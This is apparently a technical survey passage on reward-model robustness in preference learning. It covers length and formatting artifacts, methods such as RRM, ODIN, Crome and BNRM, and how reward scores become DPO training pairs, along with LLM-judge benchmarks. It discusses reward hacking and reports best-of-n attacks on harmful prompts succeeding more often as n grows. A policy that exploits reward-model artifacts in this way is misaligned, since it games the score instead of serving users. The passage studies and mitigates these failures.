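Preference labels that are sincere, and even correct, can still train a reward model to favor the wrong feature. In the dataset mentioned earlier, 80% of the chosen answers are the longer ones. Every label may be right, since complete answers tend to be longer, but a reward model that only counted words would match most of them. It would do about as well on held-out pairs from the same annotators, so ordinary validation would not expose the problem. Yet it would rank a long, wrong answer about boiling eggs above a short, correct one.

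Liu and colleagues describe this situation with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers together determine a contextual signal $S$, which measures how much better the first answer serves the prompt than the second. The two answers alone determine an artifact $A$, such as the difference in length. An arrow runs from $S$ to the label, and the open question is whether another runs from $A$. In simplified form, an annotator prefers the first answer with probability

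$$\sigma(\beta_S S + \beta_A A)$$

and the reward model ought to learn $\beta_A = 0$. But if $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated and measured on the same scale, only the sum $\beta_S + \beta_A$ affects the predictions. A model that rewards length then fits the labels exactly as well as one that rewards quality. Real datasets do contain pairs in which the shorter answer won, but those pairs are often a minority, and length is far easier to measure than quality.

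### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' robust reward model (RRM) is an ordinary pairwise reward model with extra training pairs that weaken the link between artifact and label. The extra pairs use answers borrowed from other prompts. If the two answers stay the same and the prompt changes, the artifact stays the same but the right label may change. If the prompt and one on-topic answer stay the same and the other answer varies, the artifact changes but the right label does not. Three rules set the labels:

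- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer is the chosen one.
- If neither answer belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of 0.5.

A second invented prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The annotator chose a long answer with headings and sound advice over a one-line answer that recommends ironing the stain. These two answers and the two from the egg prompt can be paired in six ways as responses to the egg prompt.

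| Pair under the egg prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Short egg answer, long egg answer | Short egg answer (original label) |
| Short egg answer, long wine answer | Short egg answer |
| Short egg answer, short wine answer | Short egg answer |
| Long egg answer, long wine answer | Long egg answer |
| Long egg answer, short wine answer | Long egg answer |
| Long wine answer, short wine answer | Tie |

A model that counts words gets the second row wrong because it prefers the long wine answer. It also gets the last row wrong, where the long wine answer ties under the egg prompt with the answer it beat under its own prompt.

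RRM adds the answers from two other prompts to each prompt's own two, giving six answers and 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight match one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and six match two borrowed answers, so each original example yields 14 new ones. Across the eight new pairs with a winner, half of the winners and half of the losers are answers that annotators originally chose. Any artifact that was more common in chosen answers is therefore, on average, equally common among these winners and losers.

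Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, in which the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. Adding 14 examples per pair would have produced almost 10 million more, most of them too easy to be useful. To filter them, they trained an ordinary reward model, based on Gemma-2-9b-it, on the original pairs and ran it on a random half of the new examples. They kept only those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For instance, they dropped an example if the model preferred the on-topic answer with 95% probability, but kept a tie that it scored at 75% instead of 50%.

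About 1.7 million of the 2.4 million examples in the final training set were additions, so the ordinary model had been off by at least 0.2 on roughly a third of the additions it scored.

The second rule assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. In the example, the long egg answer becomes the chosen answer twice, although its cooking time is wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe answer could be chosen in the same way, and that a safe and an unsafe answer would tie under an unrelated prompt. For future work, they suggest screening the chosen answers with a safety model.

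### What the added pairs leave unchanged

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that, after training on the augmented data, no causal arrow from the artifact to the label remains. They argue that such an arrow would contradict the added pairs. However, none of the added pairs contains two on-topic answers. Consider a reward model that scores answers by the formula

$$r(x,y) = t(x,y)\left(10 + \frac{\text{number of words in } y}{100}\right)$$

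where $t$ is 1 for an on-topic answer and 0 for any other. Every on-topic answer beats every off-topic one by more than 10, and two off-topic answers tie at zero, so the model fits all 14 added labels. Between two on-topic answers it always prefers the longer one, which fits 80% of the original labels in the opening example. A developer who uses a reward model to choose between several answers to one prompt compares on-topic answers almost exclusively. The bias would be fully intact there.

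The augmented data therefore don't rule out a bias towards length, though they may make it harder to learn. A network that gives every long answer a bonus, whatever the prompt, incurs extra loss on the added pairs. To avoid that loss and keep the bonus, it would have to apply the bonus only to on-topic answers. Experiments are needed to measure how often training produces such a network.

RRM also doesn't repair flipped labels. The first rule keeps every original label, and the added pairs don't show which of a prompt's own answers is better, since both beat the borrowed ones. If the annotator had marked the wrong egg answer, all five added rows in the table would be unchanged.

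### Accuracy and a planted artifact

Liu and colleagues compared RRM with the ordinary reward model on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 |

The average gives each category equal weight, and the changes in Chat, Safety and Reasoning almost cancel out. The 14-point gain on Chat Hard therefore accounts for nearly all of the 3.54-point overall gain. Many Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a test set in which the rejected answer often responds to a similar but different instruction. RRM trains on an easier version of the same task, so part of the gain may come from matching answers to prompts better rather than from ignoring length.

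Accuracy on Reasoning, which covers maths and coding, fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in these subjects, which would explain why RRM brought no gain but not why accuracy fell. A smaller version, based on Gemma-2-2b-it, showed a similar pattern. Chat Hard rose by 6.5 points, Reasoning fell by 2.2, Safety stayed the same, and the average rose from 71.01% to 72.25%.

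In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) retrained RRM on UltraFeedback alone as a baseline for their own method. They trained a pairwise and a pointwise version of each of three base models. RRM improved Chat Hard in all six cases, by 7 to 13 points. Its effects on Safety and Reasoning were positive in some cases and negative in others. In the pairwise version based on Gemma-2-9B, Safety fell by 2.8 points and Reasoning rose by 1.4, the reverse of the original result. The improvement on Chat Hard is the only category result that both teams found consistently.

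RewardBench cannot isolate the effect of a single artifact, so Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers and trained both reward models on the altered data. In the original pairs, the phrase appeared only in chosen answers. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of the answers, and had each reward model pick the best one. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The result was similar in a second test, where they added bold type and an emoji to the training data and then added the emoji to the sampled answers.

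This experiment is directly relevant to the gap in the proof. The candidates were all answers to the same prompt, so a model that first checked the topic and then looked for the phrase would have failed. RRM did not fully adopt that strategy. But the planted phrase was unrelated to quality, whereas length is often related to it, so length may be harder for a network to separate from quality.

The lengths of the selected answers also suggest that RRM is less biased towards long answers. When each model picked the best of eight answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, the ordinary model's picks averaged 3,072 characters and RRM's averaged 1,770. Without the average length of all the candidates, we can't tell whether RRM had become neutral or had begun to favour short answers. It could have learned to favour short answers because the chosen answers in its augmented training data were slightly shorter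 on average than the rejected ones.

### A separate score for length

An older method works on the on-topic answers themselves. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the label. A second term in the loss pushes the scores apart:

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

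Here $L$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. A third term keeps the weights for the two scores orthogonal. Setting the quality weights to zero could satisfy these terms, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent that. After training, they discard the length score and use only $r_Q$.

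ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. A rank correlation between reward and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN. The table gives both models' accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent.

| Test pairs | Ordinary | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Chosen answer longer | 86.8 | 82.4 |
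| Rejected answer longer | 39.3 | 45.4 |

ODIN's overall accuracy was less than a point lower than the ordinary model's, and it was more balanced between pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer and pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. But when they had chosen the shorter answer, ODIN still picked the longer one more than half the time. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs, so these accuracies imply that ODIN picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

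A reward model can still prefer longer answers when the correlation between reward and length is near zero, because Chen and colleagues compute the penalty across answers to different prompts, with the chosen and rejected answers in separate groups. The penalty includes no comparison between the lengths of two answers to the same prompt. Some of the remaining preference may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

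Liu and colleagues call ODIN a special case of their framework, with length as the only artifact. ODIN's aim fits that description, but its training signal does not. ODIN constrains the scores of on-topic answers, and RRM's added pairs do not. RRM can act on artifacts that nobody has identified, whereas ODIN needs a developer to identify and measure the artifact. Chen and colleagues left artifacts other than length to future work.

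Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, took the opposite approach and gave the reward model length as an explicit input, along with measures of refusal, toxicity and similarity between prompt and answer. On HH-RLHF, the best model's ranking score rose to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while none of their ten text-only models had reached 0.74. The higher score means that the model better predicts annotators' choices, including any biases in them. A reward model that improves in this way may therefore favor artifacts more strongly when it chooses training pairs for DPO.

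### Rewriting one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome, adds on-topic pairs that differ mainly in substance. Its training data come from four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy and relevance. Srivastava and colleagues call these causal attributes.
2. The same model rewrites answers to change one quality at a time and as little else as possible. An improved version of a weak answer beats the original, and a good answer beats its degraded version.
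3. Original and rewritten pairs also appear under an unrelated prompt, where they count as ties, as in RRM.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training set.

For the egg prompt, the second step might change "ten to twelve minutes" in the short answer to "four to five minutes". The degraded answer has the same length and format as the original, so a model has to judge the cooking time to tell which is better. The step might also correct the time in the long answer while leaving its four paragraphs and headings in place. Neither edit requires anyone to list the artifacts in advance.

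Pairs with a winner use the standard loss, and ties use

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when the margin $\Delta$ is zero. This is label smoothing with an assumed flip rate of one half. As a way of handling flipped labels, that setting would erase every preference, but here it has the intended effect, because the two answers should score the same.

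The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of three pairwise reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback. The last row shows accuracy on reWordBench, which changes the wording or form of test pairs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The benchmark was not yet public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description with help from its creators.

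| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.55 | 75.20 | 74.02 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| reWordBench | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |

Held-out accuracy (first row) is a poor guide. The three models differ by little more than a point on pairs labelled the same way as the training data, but by almost 13 points on reWordBench. Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench comes mainly from Safety and Reasoning. In the pointwise version, Crome's average lead shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.0, and it falls 3.3 points behind RRM on Chat Hard.

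Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini, whose knowledge of what makes an answer accurate or safe enters the training data through the rewrites. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B, Crome still outscored RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. They conclude that the method's strength does not come only from the rewriting model's knowledge. But the leads with Gemini were 5.3 and 8.0 points, so half or more of the advantage depended on which model did the rewriting.

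Crome doesn't fully close the gap in RRM's proof either. A model that judged substance correctly and then added a small bonus for length would fit both the rewritten pairs and the ties under unrelated prompts. One variant addresses this by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. It then labels the rewrite and the chosen answer a tie under their own prompt, so a bonus for style lowers accuracy on on-topic pairs. Among the versions tested, this variant scored highest on reWordBench, while the standard version scored highest on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues preferred the standard version, partly because a rewrite never matches the content exactly.

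Crome is expensive, since every original pair requires several calls to a large language model. It is also only partly robust when a developer uses it to pick the highest-scoring of many answers. Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of *n* answers to harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark. Attacks succeeded more often with all three models as *n* rose from 2 to 32, but the increase was smallest with Crome. The success rate went from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

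### Rewards built from a few factors

The three methods above add data or penalties aimed at artifacts. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead restrict the form of the reward. An ordinary pointwise model computes its score from thousands of internal features, each with a positive or negative weight. Their model, BNRM, computes it as

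$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the answer and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor in every answer. Neither can be negative, so one factor cannot cancel another. The method is Bayesian in that it treats both quantities as uncertain. Training fits probability distributions for them and penalises the distributions for departing from a prior that favours values near zero. A factor then contributes only if it helps to explain the labels. Duan and colleagues argue that this removes factors that mislead the model.

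A weak point in the argument is that the prior does not distinguish length from accuracy. If length predicts most of the labels, a factor for length explains them well and should remain in the model. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

Duan and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B-it, on 40,000 pairs and tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted than the chosen ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123 for BNRM. Accuracy improved much less, from 57.3% to 60.4% on the whole benchmark, and almost all of that gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5%. The reported averages imply that BNRM's accuracy on the hard part was about 36%, compared with 33.6% for the ordinary model, so it still preferred the longer,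 better-formatted but worse answer in almost two thirds of these pairs. As with ODIN, length could still matter within a pair even when its correlation with reward across many answers was low.

On RewardBench, the same small model improved from 64.5% to 72.5%, again with the largest gain in Safety. When Duan and colleagues applied the method to a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model and a curated dataset, the average score rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%.

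BNRM was also tested against label noise, a separate problem from artifacts. With noise in 40% of the 40,000 training labels, it was up to 16.7% more accurate than an ordinary reward model and about as accurate as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% noise. The prior's role is clearer here, because a model limited to a few factors has less room to memorise scattered errors.

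## How reward scores become DPO training pairs

A reward model produces scores, but DPO trains on preference pairs, so a developer has to use the scores to relabel, filter or sample pairs. Reward distillation instead trains the policy to reproduce the difference in scores directly, without labels. If the reward model is biased towards length, the bias carries through all of these methods. Correcting the reward model for flipped labels affects some of them much more than others.

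### Relabelling and filtering existing pairs

To relabel a dataset, a developer scores both answers in each pair with the reward model and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and the reward model picks the better answer 85% of the time, relabelling reduces the share of wrong labels to 15%. A reward model that was right only 75% of the time would increase it to 25%.

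The developer cannot measure this accuracy directly because the held-out labels contain flips too. If 20% of labels are flipped and the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the flips, a model that is right 85% of the time agrees with the held-out labels on only $0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2$, or 71%, of pairs. At this flip rate, relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels as long as the model agrees with more than 68% of the held-out labels.

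A reward model's wrong labels can do more harm than random flips, even when there are fewer of them, because they follow the model's biases instead of being scattered. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and relabelled every pair with it. The new labels favoured the longer summary in 61% of the examples, counting a summary as longer if it had at least 10% more tokens. Fisch and colleagues attribute this to a bias that the model learned from the human labels.

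Filtering by score gap removes pairs whose answers have nearly equal reward scores. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this helped when close pairs were the most likely to be mislabelled, but not when labels were flipped at random. Fisch and colleagues give another reason to avoid pairs of similar answers. They analysed DPO for a simplified policy that ignores word order and found that training can make the chosen answer less likely, and that this happens faster when the two answers share most of their words. The probability moves to texts that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

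The pair with the widest gap is not always the best choice, though, because the gap doesn't measure how good the chosen answer is. Suppose the policy already writes answers that score about 2. A pair with scores of 1 and −3 has a gap of 4, but training on it promotes an answer worse than the policy's usual ones. A pair with scores of 3 and 2.5 has a gap of only 0.5, but its chosen answer is worth learning from.

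*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) introduces fDPO, which uses reward scores to filter preference pairs during training. Before each pass through the data, the policy generates one answer to every prompt, and a reward model scores both that answer and the chosen one. If the policy's answer scores higher, fDPO drops the pair for the rest of training. The filter therefore becomes stricter as the policy improves.

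Morimura and colleagues argue that a poor chosen answer does more harm than a good rejected one. Probabilities sum to one, so making a poor answer more likely takes probability away from better ones. Rejecting a good answer does less harm because the policy usually has many others. In an experiment with a 160-million-parameter model, the quality of the answers in the dataset affected DPO more than it affected reinforcement learning with a reward model. fDPO outperformed DPO on data of mixed quality.

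*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* instead emphasizes a clear gap between the two answers. Morimura and colleagues' largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so their results don't show which consideration matters more for a large, capable policy.

A reward model biased towards length would also distort fDPO. If the policy generated a long answer to the egg question, the reward model could score it above the short, correct one. The filter would then drop a correctly labelled pair because its chosen answer was short.

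### Taking the best and worst of several answers

To build on-policy pairs, a developer can sample several answers to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and train on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The gap between those two scores reflects both the difference in quality and the difference in the reward model's error on each answer.

Suppose that among answers to one prompt, true quality and reward error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The highest and lowest of five normal draws are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 3.29. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of this gap. The chosen answer is therefore better than the rejected one by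 1.64 on average, and reward error adds the other 1.64 to the score gap.

| Answers sampled | Gap in quality | Gap in error | Pairs with the worse answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 3% |

Sampling more answers increases the gap in error, but it also increases the gap in quality, so wrong labels become rarer. Independent errors also largely average out over prompts. For example, the reward model might overrate an answer that mentions cold water for one prompt and an answer that opens with a question for the next. Neither feature is consistently more common in the chosen answers, so the updates to the policy partly cancel.

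A reward model's bias toward longer answers does not average out across prompts, because it favors length every time. Suppose the model also adds 0.5 to the score for each standard deviation of length, and length is unrelated to quality. The chosen answer is then the longer one in 61% of pairs when the developer samples two answers per prompt, 71% with five and 77% with ten. Sampling more answers therefore removes random mistakes but strengthens the length bias in the training pairs. With five answers, the chosen one is on average 0.78 standard deviations longer than the rejected one.

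Choosing a less extreme pair would not improve the balance between quality and length, because under these assumptions the average gap in quality is twice the average gap in length, however wide the gap in scores. Limiting the difference in length, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, reduces the length bias, but developers can set such limits only for artifacts they have thought to measure.

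The calculation also assumes that reward errors are equally large at every score. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) observes that rewards are more reliable when they are very high or very low, and it filters the answers used in PPO training on that basis. It measures reliability by $R^2$, the share of the variation in actual scores that the rewards explain.

Selection alone causes some of this effect. In the example above, $R^2$ is 0.50 across all answers and 0.64 across only the best and worst of five, although the reward model's errors are no smaller at the extremes. Real errors may even be larger there. If a weakness in the reward model gives a few answers scores that are far too high, picking the maximum will select them.

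### When does correcting for flips change the pairs?

Uniform label flips move every preference probability towards one half without reversing any preference, as the section on faulty labels showed. With unlimited data, a pairwise reward model would therefore rank the answers in the same order whether or not its loss corrected for the flips. Best-worst selection and relabelling use only that order, so each would produce the same pairs with either loss. A filter that keeps the 30% of pairs with the widest margins would also keep the same pairs.

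Real datasets are finite, so the correction can matter in practice. The URM reward model did better in Wang and colleagues' best-of-20 tests, which also depend only on the order of the scores. That improvement must come from what the model learned from finite data, perhaps because it memorised fewer flipped labels.

Uneven noise can change the order even with unlimited data, but only for pairs whose labels are flipped more than half the time. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, study a kind of noise that makes flips more likely when two answers are close. The probability of a flip is

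$$1 - \sigma\big(\alpha\,(r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l))\big)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $y_w$ the truly better answer and $\alpha$ a positive number. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the flip rate is 27% at a reward gap of 2 and 12% at a gap of 4. It never exceeds 50%, so an ideal pairwise model still prefers the better answer in every pair.

Two other uses, filtering and distillation, depend on the size of the margin, so a flip correction changes their results even with unlimited data. With 20% of labels flipped, an ideal model's margins cannot exceed 1.39, so a filter that keeps only margins above 1.5 would discard the whole dataset. Distillation copies the size of each margin into the policy.

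### Distilling the score gap

A binary label records which answer scored higher and discards by how much. Fisch and colleagues keep that information by training the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the explicit ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \Big(\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

The first difference comes from the reward model and the second from the policy. As in DPO, subtraction removes the partition function. Swapping the two answers leaves the loss unchanged, so the pairs need no labels. The developer can compute all the explicit rewards once before training.

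Suppose the reward model scores the short egg answer 1 point higher than the long one, and scores the better of two answers to another prompt 4 points higher than the worse one. Relabelling would treat the two pairs alike. With $\beta = 0.1$, distillation increases the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one until it has risen by 10 in the first pair and 40 in the second.

DPO has no such stopping point when each pair has a single label. Fisch and colleagues prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss is lowest when every margin is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$. Some policies that reach this minimum give almost no probability to the chosen answers and favour texts absent from the training data. IPO, with its fixed target margin, is a special case of distillation in which every pair has the same score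 gap.

If the training pairs covered every possible answer, minimising the distillation loss would give exactly the policy that maximises the reward under a KL penalty. This holds for any finite reward function, including a biased one. For example, at $\beta = 0.1$, a length bonus of 0.5 in the explicit reward becomes a difference of 5 in log-probability.

Fisch and colleagues guard against a faulty reward model by training several. For each batch, they train the policy to match the one closest to its current implicit rewards. They also add the penalty $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the policy gives little probability to answers that the reference model often generates. They call this pessimistic because, in theory, it maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable reward model in the set.

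The distillation experiment used the relabelled Reddit summaries, with the model that had supplied the labels as the judge. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across sets. The pessimistic version used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different share of longer winners. Every label agreed with the judge, so the experiment tested robustness to a shift in the preference for length, not to flipped labels.

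When the longer summary won in at most half of the training pairs, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling the set of five reward models generally worked best. When it won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best. The judge favoured longer summaries, so the hardest training sets were those that trained the policy to write short ones. Doing well on those sets meant recovering the judge's preferences, including its bias towards length.

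Using five reward models helped because they favoured different summary lengths. When the training data favoured short summaries, the model that best matched the policy was often one that favoured long ones. Using checkpoints from a single training run did not help, so a developer may need to know which artifact to vary across the models.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, without any artificial shift, distillation improved only slightly on DPO. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the DPO policy's answers beat the starting model's in 64.2% of comparisons, against 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for distillation from the set of five. In direct comparisons, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

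### POWER-DL

Even with a good reward model or careful annotators, the data can mislead a policy about answers that appear rarely. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways this happens. The policy may learn to favour a poor answer that won its few comparisons by luck, or it may abandon something the starting model did well because a good answer lost by luck.

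Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case of the first problem in which a bad answer, with a reward of 0, appears in only one comparison, against an answer with a reward of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bad answer wins that comparison 27% of the time. They prove that, in such cases, DPO's average reward can fall more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. This happens with a probability of at least about 10%, no matter how many comparisons of other answers the dataset contains.

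Their remedy, POWER, trains the policy to do well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. This is what they mean by robust rewards, and it does not involve training a separate reward model. The objective also rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers, with a weight for each answer. With weights equal to one over the answer's length, the practical loss is

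$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POWER}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where

$$m = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\eta$ is a setting, not a flip rate. Unlike DPO's loss, this one has no reference model, and it compares average log-probabilities per token, so long answers don't count for more just because they have more tokens. Its second term, which DPO lacks, directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

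Dynamic labels (the DL in POWER-DL) address the second problem, good answers that lose by luck. Each pair has a soft label $l$, which starts at 1. The policy trains on the original label with weight $l$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-l$. For a pair with a single annotation, the label changes after each step according to

$$l \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,\sigma(m)$$

where $\sigma(m)$ is the policy's current estimate that the label is right. If that estimate is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the label moves from 1 to 0.94. In a simplified setting, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the label of a rarely compared pair reaches the policy's estimate before the policy has moved far, after which the pair has no effect. For frequently compared answers, the policy learns the observed preference first. Their pseudocode starts the labels at 0, which would train on every pair in reverse and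 is presumably a slip.

This procedure relies on the starting model wherever data are scarce. If that model already favours long answers, the rare labels that contradict it will lose influence, as they do in correction methods based on the policy's margins. Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER-DL for chance errors and leave its interaction with a systematically wrong reward to future work.

They tested it with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models in four settings. In two, the policy learned from existing HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback pairs. In the other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt (ten in one setting, five in the other), and the answers that a reward model called ArmoRM scored highest and lowest formed the pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, which estimate how often the judge would prefer the policy's answer if both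 answers were equally long. SimPO is an earlier method that also averages over tokens and omits the reference model.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, best and worst of 10 | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
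| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL beat DPO by 13.0 points in the first setting and by 4.5 to 6.3 points in the others. Dynamic labels accounted for 2.0 to 3.6 points. With the best and worst of five, the ordinary win rates were 43.8% for POWER-DL and 43.6% for DPO, and five other methods, including cDPO and ROPO, had higher ordinary win rates than POWER-DL. POWER-DL's gain over DPO in that setting appears only after adjusting for length, which suggests that its answers were about as appealing as DPO's but shorter.

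The results provide little evidence about which pairs to choose, because the settings with existing pairs started from much weaker models. The two best-worst settings also differed in their prompts and sampling temperature, as well as in the number of answers.

On best-worst pairs, cDPO and ROPO, which both allow for flipped labels, beat DPO by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. This is weak evidence for the calculation that such pairs contain few flips. But on existing pairs, the two methods ranged from 1.5 points worse than DPO to 2.7 points better, so the small gains may have little to do with how the pairs were chosen.

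### Repeated rounds

A developer can sample new answers from the trained policy, score them with the same reward model and train again. Suppose each round uses distillation, reaches its optimum and takes the previous round's policy as its reference model. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Three rounds then have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ a third as large, and they amplify errors along with quality. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the reward model overrates by 0.1 becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer, after one round and 20 times as likely after three. The reward model repeats its mistake each time it scores the same answer, so errors that would have been harmless in one round can build up.

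Quality also becomes harder to select for as the policy improves. Once nearly every sampled egg answer gives the right cooking time, the remaining score differences come mostly from error and length. In the earlier example with five answers and no length bonus, if the standard deviation of quality falls from 1 to 0.5 while the error's stays at 1, the highest- and lowest-scored answers differ on average by 0.52 in quality and 2.08 in error. The share of wrong labels rises from 8% to 22%.

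Keeping the original reference model in every round limits the damage in distillation, because the ideal policy stays the same and further rounds only bring the trained policy closer to it. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels for the policy's latest answers can correct many of the reward model's random errors. But if the annotators favour longer answers, the new labels will have the same bias, and each round will begin with longer answers than the last.

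## How MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 score a policy

Liu and colleagues used MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 to evaluate the policies they trained with RRM, and much other work on DPO uses one or both benchmarks. Both rely on an LLM judge, so a score depends on the judge's preferences as well as the policy's answers. MT-Bench averages the judge's grades for individual answers, while AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed baseline model.

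### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. In one question, the model must first write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

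For each turn, GPT-4 writes a short explanation and then grades the answer from 1 to 10. For the first turn, it receives the question and the answer. For the second, it receives the whole conversation but grades only the second answer. The MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 grades.

Maths questions need an extra step because a wrong answer can mislead GPT-4 even on a problem it can solve by itself. In a small test, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem independently first and added its solution to the judge's prompt.

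The grading prompt lists depth and level of detail among its criteria, which probably favours longer answers. Zheng and colleagues also wrote a prompt for comparing two answers, which includes an instruction to ignore length. The grading prompt has no such instruction, and no later scoring step corrects for length.

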